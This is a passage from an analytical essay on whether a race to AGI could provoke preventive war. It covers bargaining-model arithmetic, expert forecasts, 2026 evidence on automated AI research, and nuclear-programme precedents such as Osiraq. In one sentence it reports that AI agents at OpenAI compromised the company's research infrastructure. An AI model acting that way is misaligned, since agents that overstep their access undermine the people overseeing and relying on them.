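The model's strongest assumption is that the winner of a war keeps the benefits for ever and the loser never recovers. An attack on an AI programme would probably be much less decisive. It might destroy chips and buildings, but the victim would still have trained people, published research and a strong motive to rebuild.

Suppose instead that an attack costs 0.2, holds the declining state's chances at 0.5 for a while, and then lets them fall to 0.40 anyway. If the division of benefits follows those chances, each period of delay saves the attacker 0.1, and less once discounted. Two periods of delay are worth 0.17, which is less than the attack costs, so the delay must last at least three periods, which are worth 0.24. If the attack costs as much as one full period's benefits, even a permanent delay, which saves at most 0.9, is not worth it. Campaigns expected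 to gain a few months of delay therefore make sense only if they cost very little, the expected loss is much larger than in this example, or the attacker can use the time to catch up.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a related criticism of the theory itself. Earlier versions did not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem, unless one side destroys the other. If both states survive, they will have to bargain again, and the same distrust may remain.

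The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war even when a peaceful deal would be better for the country. This can happen only if winning a war would give the faction a better chance of staying in power than settling would. Leaders who expected to fall from office for letting a rival reach AGI first might be in that position. War is less likely to tempt them if losing it would also remove them from power.

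Some of the model's other simplifications matter especially for AI. It assumes that both states know the odds and care only about average outcomes, but a frightened government may give extra weight to the worst case. It also assumes that the rising state cannot choose to slow the shift in power. Finally, it assumes that AI stays under its owner's control, so it does not describe well the choice of a laggard that fears an accident more than domination. Such a state would gain little from a larger share of the benefits.

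### Size, speed, durability and nearness

Four properties of the expected shift in power affect whether a state would attack. People often describe the state of the race with one number, such as a lead of seven months, but that number measures none of these properties directly.

The size of a shift in power is the change in what each state could win by fighting or threatening to fight. A state with a large lead in AI research may gain little power over its rival if the rival's nuclear forces can still retaliate. It could gain much more from a smaller lead that let it expose those forces or shut down the rival's military communications.

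The speed of the decline matters because each period gives the rising state another chance to make concessions. In the worked example, a sudden fall in the declining state's power from 0.5 to 0.4 leads to war, but the same fall in two equal steps does not. After the first step, the declining state could still get 4.3 by fighting, so the rising state would have to give it at least 0.7 of that period's benefits to keep the peace. Because the declining state can count on that concession, waiting from the start is worth at least 4.87 to it, compared with 4.80 for attacking.

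A fast enough change would leave no time for such payments. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked AI experts what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster within five years. The military balance would probably change more slowly than the technology.

Concessions can also cause sudden shifts in power. Fearon showed in later work that two states can bargain peacefully over territory that is itself a source of military strength, as long as each concession changes the balance only a little. Bargaining can fail if one concession changes the balance sharply, perhaps because it includes a mountain pass. Powell finds that if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, the change has to be fairly large for bargaining to fail. Selling a rival somewhat better AI chips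 each year resembles the gradual case, but handing over a model that can automate research might shift the balance suddenly, as giving up the pass would.

Durability is how long the new balance lasts. Suppose the declining state's chances fall to 0.40 for five periods and then return to 0.5. If peace holds throughout, waiting is worth 5.13 and attacking is worth 4.80, so the state waits. But the recovery is also a sudden shift, this time against the leader. Just before it happens, attacking is worth 5.8 to the leader (if it too would lose 0.2 by fighting) and waiting is worth at most 5.5. A temporary lead can therefore reassure the declining state but tempt the leader to attack before the lead disappears. If the declining state foresees this, the prospect of catching up will reassure it less.

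Nearness is how soon the shift will begin. It differs from speed, which is how long the shift takes once it begins. A shift could be ten years away and then take only a month. A state facing a distant shift can usually wait and attack later if it has to. In the meantime it enjoys the benefits of peace, delays the harm a war would do, and may find out that the danger was imaginary.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that in five periods the declining state will lose all its power, and that it will find out just in time to attack. Attacking now is worth 4.80, while waiting and attacking only if the danger proves real is worth 4.94, so the state waits. But suppose the rival's defences will improve so much over those five periods that an attack will no longer be possible. Unless the rival offers compensation, waiting is then worth only 3.52, and the state attacks now. It does so because it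 is about to lose the chance to attack, even though the danger is no closer than before.

A government could lose the chance to stop its rival by force long before the rival reaches AGI. The rival might spread its computing over many sites, find the intruders in its networks or use less advanced AI to improve its defences. The government's deadline is therefore the last date on which an attack could still work. If that date is years before AGI, the pressure to attack could peak while AGI still seems far away.

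### Attacking on suspicion

In the model, both states can see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider shifts that one state might be hiding. They argue that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment, not general economic growth, so a state can choose whether to bring one about. If its rival can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to invest in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of any investment.

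The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how sure a state must be that it will lose power before it attacks. With C at 0.2 and both sides agreeing on the odds, the declining state attacks to stop its chances from falling to 0.40 only if it thinks that fall is at least 78 percent likely. If its chances might fall to zero, 16 percent is enough. About five in every six attacks launched at that 16 percent threshold would hit a rival that was not about to gain that much power. Such a rival is also unlikely to hand over its benefits to prevent an attack it does not expect. If it offers only the usual half, the threshold falls to about 4 percent. A more damaging war raises the threshold. With C at 2 and the rival offering all its benefits, the declining state must be about 56 percent sure that its chances will fall to zero.

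This argument applies only partly to AI. A government that decides to build a weapon can cancel it if a rival threatens war. American AI companies invest for profit, and a foreign threat would probably not stop them unless Washington stepped in. Much of their work is visible, however. IAPS expects Chinese intelligence to follow technical developments inside American AI projects, because American information security is probably too weak to prevent it. China might therefore see the shift coming but be unable to deter it, which would leave it worse off than in the transparent case that Debs and Monteiro describe.

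The last steps towards artificial general intelligence would be the easiest to hide. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but outsiders might not know whether the models inside had begun to improve themselves quickly, or whether the armed forces were already using them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, as Russia expected to beat Japan in 1904, and the prospect of a sudden shift in power would give at least one of them a reason to attack before it happened.

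### How likely is a preventive war over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash apply the theory to AGI through the four variables introduced earlier, of which the most important is the character of the shift in power. Their revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, puts the odds of attack highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting gain for whoever is first. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. This agrees with the simple model, in which a large, sudden and permanent loss of power is the most dangerous.

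How well an attack would work depends partly on how companies build AGI. If AGI requires enormous concentrations of computing power, a few data centres might be critical, and destroying them could cause a real delay. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to remove that weakness. Once in place, such protection should make an attack less tempting, though a rival might feel pressed to act before construction is finished.

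The main concern about attacking is escalation. A state might attack if it believed it could stop its rival without starting a general war, since such a war could cause the destruction it was trying to avoid. Large, open strikes on a nuclear power carry a high risk of general war, while covert sabotage is less risky but also likely to achieve less.

The last factor is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash include in this the excessive demands that a stronger rival might make without using force, which is close to the fear of a bad peace that Fearon describes. A government convinced that its enemies are committed to destroying it has less to gain from waiting, and much less to lose by starting a war, than one that expects only hard bargaining.

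The framework helps explain the paper's conclusion that preventive war is unlikely, because leaders would need to hold three beliefs at once to justify an attack. They must expect an enormous and lasting loss of power, think that force would prevent it, and think that they could avoid a ruinous response. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, concludes from the paper that persuading governments that AGI will transform the world may prepare them for it, but also strengthens one of the beliefs that could lead to an attack.

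Burdette repeated the overall judgement in a November 2025 article with Mueller and two other colleagues for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND's summary lists preventive war as one of six ways AI might contribute to a war, none of which the four think likely. They distinguish preventive war from the case in which AI makes a state strong enough to see new opportunities for aggression. A state in that position attacks because it is confident, and no promise from its rival would remove the motive.

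The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from the same theory and reaches a more worrying conclusion. It argues that commitment problems, and to a lesser extent secrecy, create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. The conclusions differ partly because the essay is about superintelligence rather than AGI. A state facing superintelligence might expect to lose nearly all its bargaining power, while the effects of AGI could be much smaller and slower. But even a total loss does not justify an attack if the war would be destructive enough, so the essay's conclusion also depends on the attack working and on a nuclear-armed victim not responding with devastating force. It is difficult to see how China or the United States could count on that today.

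A leader that already had AGI might be better able to count on it. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. In the model, that leader would be the declining state, with a lower cost of war and a challenger about to take away its advantage.

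## How do leaders judge how near and how large the gap is?

The states in the bargaining models know how much power they are about to lose, or at least the odds of losing it. Real leaders have to work this out from intelligence reports, company announcements and forecasts that change every few months. If they guess wrong, they might attack to stop a breakthrough that was not coming, or do nothing while a real one approaches.

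### Reality and perception

Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes what AGI would allow a state to do from what leaders believe it would allow. In his account, the race causes a war only if it gives some leader a motive to use force, such as insecurity or a feeling of invincibility, and that leader then decides that force is a good idea, given its likely results and risks. Both steps depend on what the leader believes. Fearon may be right that AGI could not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, but a government that has not accepted his argument could still attack to prevent such a strike. A laboratory close to a real breakthrough, however, will provoke nobody if foreign governments dismiss its announcements as marketing.

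Better information would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. Mueller observes that when major wars occur, much of the blame usually lies with clever leaders who made poor decisions despite having reasonably good information. Foreign audiences can also nearly always find actions or words that fit their suspicions. Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to dominate them could take a new American data centre as proof and dismiss a promise of restraint as a trick.

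The thresholds in the bargaining model help explain why Mueller, in his RAND paper, thought uncertainty could either encourage or discourage an attack. A state that might lose all its power needed to be only 16 percent sure of the danger to justify an attack that would do little damage, but about 56 percent sure to justify a much more damaging war. A government that is now 30 percent sure can therefore justify the less damaging attack but not the war. Its uncertainty encourages the attack if it used to feel safe, and discourages the war if it used to think disaster was certain. Uncertainty of this kind favours limited, deniable measures over open war, provided the limited measures would work.

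Leaders also tend to avoid large risks when they recognize them, which Mueller considers a reason for calm. But desperation can overcome this caution, as it did in Japan in 1941, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

A government may hold several estimates at once. According to AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians have different ideas of what is uncertain, even when they work for the same state. Participants also differed in RAND's exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Those who expected a first-mover advantage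 recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

### How near does AGI look in late 2026?

Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from the companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour.

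That last figure measures how long the agents ran, as Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out, and an agent can run all day without discovering anything. Yet Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for each human day. An intelligence analyst could easily misread it the same way and conclude that American research had already become several times faster.

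OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November, with figures closer to what a government would want to know. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still described people as central to the work.

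Agents still could not finish most of these tasks alone, but a frightened government would be more likely to notice that their success rate had doubled in seven months. The September report gives some support to a calmer reading. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest, because the hardest work to automate will take up more of researchers' time and because experiments need computing power.

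Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* essay, have drawn more dramatic conclusions, and they revised their estimates several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for when coding would be automated from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would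 arrive before 2029.

The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4 percent. In their forecasts, simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model gave a median of February 2027 once they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

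The result depends heavily on one rough estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought it urgent, and they could not determine why their earlier model had gone wrong. A model that has just been so wrong about the present is a weak basis for a forecast to the nearest month. But several of their extrapolations also point to 2027 without assuming any further speed-up from automation, so a government could not safely dismiss the date.

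| Who | When | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | September 2025 | Full AGI | 15 to 30 years away |
| Karl Mueller | September 2025 | AGI that can improve itself | Not before the 2030s |
| Miles Brundage | September 2025 | AI that does almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |
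| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |

Kreps, Mueller and Brundage gave their dates in the same RAND volume, so a minister who asked all three in 2025 could have heard anything from two years to thirty. Dates of 2040 or later now look less plausible than the earlier ones, because agents already do a good part of a leading laboratory's routine research. Mueller also assumed that economies, armed forces and national leaders would need more than a few years to make wide use of AGI after it arrived, and OpenAI's figures don't contradict that.

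### How large is the gap?

How much automated research widens a gap depends on whether the laggard speeds up too. If a leader that is six months ahead doubles its pace and the laggard does not, the gap after a year will be 18 months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the gap will stay at six months. A foreign government would need to know both rates to tell these cases apart. METR's estimate covers only one American company, and the government may learn little from published models about what either side uses internally.

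Leaders could not judge how much a gap matters from figures alone, even perfect ones. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every confident AI policy makes unstated assumptions about three questions: whether progress leads to superintelligence or levels off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds. If superintelligence is coming and copying is hard, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If progress levels off, the same lead might matter less than how widely each country uses AI.

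According to the essay, if superintelligence is possible and easy to copy, arriving first may bring only a brief advantage, but letting a rival arrive first still leaves a period of vulnerability. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the finished model too. If both governments shared this view, the American lead would look temporary, which could reassure Beijing but tempt Washington to use it while it lasted.

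The answers also depend partly on what governments do. Tighter export controls make copying harder, and according to the essay, China's choice to race or hold back will probably depend partly on how difficult catching up looks. The United States could therefore help start a race by basing its policy on the assumption of one.

### Is a long wait or a fast race more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Her chapter starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst. Telling the two apart is harder with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because the important progress is in data, code and private computer clusters. Kreps points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when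 deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She proposes shortening the murky period by moving to AGI faster, while letting governments and rival companies see enough to follow what is happening. Test results, the scale of training runs and energy use could indicate progress without exposing a company's designs. She thinks AGI, once it exists, could make crises safer by forecasting the effects of sanctions or a blockade. Rivals that ran separate systems but shared methods for testing them might agree on the likely consequences of a move, even if they disagreed about everything else.

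Kreps accepts that secrecy may have advantages. A state that opens up while its rival does not could fall behind, and leaders who treated an AI forecast as neutral truth might make worse decisions than before. Mueller is more doubtful that a shared forecast would help. He does not expect AI to stop leaders from making bad decisions with good information, and a shared forecast would just be more good information.

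Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed itself is the danger. Companies that fear losing the race cut corners on testing and security. They used to hold back finished models for months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Three leading American companies have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors relax theirs. Brundage expects military competition to produce the same pressure with higher stakes. He adds that the ideas and habits that eventually steadied the Cold War took a long time to develop, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information.

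A simple formula helps to show what divides them. If the chance of a disastrous crisis is a steady h per year and the dangerous period lasts T years, the total chance is

1 − e^(−hT)

Kreps wants to shorten the approach to artificial general intelligence, while Brundage worries that moving faster raises the danger in each year. With a 2 percent danger each year, a ten-year approach carries a total risk of about 18 percent. Halving the time to five years leaves the total about the same if the yearly danger doubles to 4 percent, and raises it to about 26 percent if the yearly danger triples. Moving faster is safer only if the yearly danger rises by a smaller factor than the time falls. Nobody can measure the yearly danger, but the events of 2026 give some idea of whether it is rising or falling.

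OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Brundage had predicted this sort of failure, although the company did slow down when it found the problem. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing devoted to certain experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved much of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so the total hardly fell. In September, Kahn reported, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, which suggests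 that he did not think competition alone would leave enough room for caution.

OpenAI's two reports are also examples of the openness Kreps recommends, and the company wants the law to require it and others to track publicly how far they have automated AI research. Openness can correct exaggerated fear, but it will increase fear if the truth is alarming. It did not calm people in 2026, when METR's estimate led the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to bring their dates forward sharply and call for an industry-wide pause.

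Kreps also assumed that full AGI was at least 15 years away. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, the murky period will be short whatever governments do, and her main reason for going faster largely disappears. Her case for openness remains, and Brundage similarly calls for common standards and independent audits. Some of his predicted dates were too early. He expected AI to surpass people in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, but ten months later OpenAI's agents were succeeding at only a quarter of their tasks in one important kind of programming. Still, the evidence from 2026 fits his account of the danger better than hers.

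### Would there be a single moment of defeat?

Mazarr doubts that either side will face a sudden and complete loss. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, probably over a longer period than some enthusiasts suggest, and to arrive in some fields well before others. In biology and strategic decision-making, for example, so many causes interact, and chance matters so much, that greater machine intelligence may not bring proportionate gains. Even when AI makes a discovery, scientists must confirm it and factories must make any resulting products. He also thinks true superintelligence will probably need new training methods and more complex arrangements of computing hardware, which would make progress even more uneven.

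If Mazarr is right, there would be no single date on which the leader could impose absolute control, and no obvious last chance for the laggard to attack. He thinks the greater danger may be a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm that nobody intended. Attacking the other great power would do little to prevent most of these.

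OpenAI's figures support the idea that AI will surpass people at different tasks at different times, since its agent is good at watching a training run but poor at writing the code to serve a model. The evidence for a long transition is much weaker. Many small advances could still take only a year or two if AI speeds up the research behind them, and METR's estimate suggests that this has begun. Uneven progress may also do little to reassure leaders if an early advance is in an area that matters for war, such as breaking into computer networks.

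If there is no clear threshold, as Mazarr argues, a government has no obvious moment to attack, but it also can't be sure when the danger has passed. Kreps thinks this ambiguity makes states miscalculate. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believe advantages will come quickly might act dangerously even if they are mistaken, and that attitudes could change if a single important threshold did appear. A public announcement that AI had replaced a laboratory's human researchers might look like such a threshold to a foreign government, even if little changed in practice at first.

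### What do American and Chinese leaders believe?

The US government describes AI development as a race without committing to the idea that whoever reaches AGI first will win everything. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, but the plan also endorses open-source and open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run. Kreps cites this endorsement as support for openness. A government convinced that the first AGI would bring lasting dominance would have little reason to encourage companies to give powerful models away.

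Leaders' statements have been more combative but hardly more precise. President Trump declared in July 2025 that America would win the AI race. The following month David Sacks, his AI adviser, rejected the idea of a rapid take-off to AGI, arguing that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance. The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project-style programme in 2024 took AGI more seriously as a goal, but it only advises Congress. In early 2026, Mazarr described the prevailing American view as an assumption that the United States was ahead and could stay there. A foreign planner could find evidence both that Washington expected a decisive advantage and that it did not.

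Chinese policy documents put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan beginning in 2026 kept AI Plus as a priority. Xi Jinping had similarly told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

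Scholars who study Chinese views mostly agree that Beijing is not preparing for a sudden defeat. According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. They also see open-source models as a long-term way to gain influence abroad. IAPS finds that influential Chinese figures are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. These are second-hand accounts of what officials think, and experts who talk to foreigners may not know what the leadership believes in private.

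Chinese companies do not all share the official emphasis. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. American officials could take this as proof that China is racing, even if Chinese officials regard it as one company's ambition.

There is no clear public sign that Beijing replaced its policy of AI adoption with a race to AGI in 2026. Chinese developers seemed to be closing the gap in early autumn, but a policy of following closely and copying what works could produce the same result. The US and Chinese governments also talked about AI that autumn, which suggests concern about its risks but doesn't show that either expects to lose. The essay republished by Kritik Bakis predicts that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, so China's 2025 policy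 may be a poor guide to what it would do in a crisis.

Much of the evidence about Chinese beliefs is also older than the most alarming evidence about AI. An official in Beijing who expected slow progress at the start of 2026 has since seen OpenAI's agents double their success rate on some research tasks and American forecasters predict a superhuman AI researcher within about a year. The official may think these claims are exaggerated, perhaps to attract investors. But if China's leaders have become frightened, they may have good reason not to say so while they decide how to respond.

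## What did states do when rivals neared the nuclear bomb?

About thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. Rivals often watched for years with poor information, while their leaders argued about how close the bomb was and how much it would change. This is the closest record of the choice governments might face over AGI, and Mueller used it in his RAND paper to work out what might lead to attacks on AI programmes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the bomb, but calls the analogy imperfect.

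### How often states attacked

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation did not deter them, and the prospect of international condemnation seemed to make little difference. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not show whether the cases were well chosen.

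States rarely attacked their rivals' nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which predates the recent bombing of Iran, counts a little over a dozen attacks against states without nuclear weapons. They hit the programmes of only four countries (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria), and most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Governments seriously considered attacking the programmes of at least six other countries (China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa) but did not attack.

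Some states came close to attacking. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation. That seems to contradict the statistics. But the dataset counts serious consideration together with actual attacks, so it may be better at explaining why governments consider attacking than why they go ahead. Leaders who drew back often mentioned the drawbacks of attacking.

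The cases below differ in how near the bomb seemed and how much leaders thought it would change.

| Case | How near the bomb seemed | How much it would change | Main response | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Several years away | A great deal | Offer of international control, then an arms build-up | None |
| China, 1963–64 | Within a year or two | A great deal to Kennedy; less to Johnson's advisers | Let the test go ahead | None |
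| Iraq, 1981 | A few years away, in Israel's view | Israel's survival | Air strike on one reactor | Disputed: none to 15 years |
| Syria, 2007 | Years away, but the reactor was nearly ready | Israel's security | Air strike on one reactor | Apparently permanent |
| Iran, around 2010 | One to several years away | A great deal | Cyber sabotage and sanctions | Almost none to two years |
| Iran, from June 2025 | Months away, in Israel's view | Israel's survival | Two bombing campaigns | Unknown |

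### The Soviet Union and China

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for roughly four years, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, and President Truman's government did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. This is the nearest precedent for the AGI monopoly that Burdette and Demelash think a state might fight to keep. In 1946 Truman's government proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The United States then relied on secrecy, a growing arsenal and a new alliance with Western Europe.

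A preventive war against the Soviet Union looked unattractive to American officials. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time than they did. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953.

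According to Fuhrmann, some prominent Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson had publicly ruled out preventive war in June 1950. President Truman chose to race instead and ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955, three years after the United States did.

This is some evidence against the fear that a state with a monopoly on AGI would attack, but it is a single case, and the state with the nuclear monopoly had too few weapons to win a war quickly.

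Nobody in Washington doubted that China was close to getting the bomb. President Kennedy was deeply worried, and his officials considered options including using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union might cooperate against the Chinese programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest.

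President Johnson's advisers were less alarmed. The expected date of the Chinese bomb had hardly changed since Kennedy's time, but the government now expected it to do less damage. A State Department study concluded in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly alter the balance of power, because China would risk its own destruction by using it. That September, Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and the test came a month later. Fuhrmann also attributes American restraint to the expected military consequences of an attack.

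Later evidence mostly supports that lower estimate. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that were meant to force another state to change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to succeed. Leaders who expect AGI to give them overwhelming coercive power may be making the same mistake, though AGI could bring economic and conventional military gains that the bomb did not.

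The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, almost five years after China first tested a bomb. Soviet threats helped persuade Beijing to resume border talks, but China kept its weapons.

### Iraq in 1981

Osiraq was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had agreed to supply in 1975. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Saddam Hussein had publicly called the purchase a step towards an Arab atomic bomb, and in December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build one.

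Israel tried other measures before bombing Iraq's Osiraq reactor. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a 2004 thesis, finds that Israel used diplomatic pressure to delay Iraq's nuclear programme while preparing a military strike. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Israeli agents also damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory in 1979, and may have murdered engineers working for Iraq. None of this stopped construction, and in June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

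Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor, Saddam would have produced several bombs and Israel would have been lost. An Iraqi bomb was still years away, but Israel's deadline for attacking was much earlier because, as the Israeli research institute INSS (2018) explains, an attacker can destroy a reactor only before it is "hot".

Israel's former prime minister Ehud Barak claimed that the raid on Iraq's reactor delayed the country's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Reiter argues that it caused no substantial delay and may have sped the program up. The disagreement starts with how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, while a bomb needs several kilograms. The Israeli figure implied about one bomb a year, but the US Congressional Research Service thought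 the first would most likely take 10 to 30 years, even if Iraq evaded every inspection.

Reiter does not think Iraq could have evaded them. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries.

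After the raid on Osiraq, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq remained in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the reactor had been destroyed while the new work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their facilities.

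Reiter discusses an opposing argument by Jeremy Tamsett, who thinks the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which created problems it could not overcome. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed the reactor could produce 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above the other estimates. He also thinks Iraq was making progress with uranium. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand, and its chief scientist expected to have enough material for a bomb in 1993 or 1994.

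Reiter's case that Osiraq was a poor route to a bomb is stronger than his evidence that the raid accelerated the programme. Saddam had ordered a bomb before the attack, so some of the later growth might have happened anyway. The Iraqi scientists whose accounts Reiter uses also disagree with one another, and one was accused of exaggerating his role. But the programme clearly became larger and harder to detect after the raid. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped it. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might well have had a bomb by the mid-1990s.

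### Syria and the advantage of striking early

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were also far from certain that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme.

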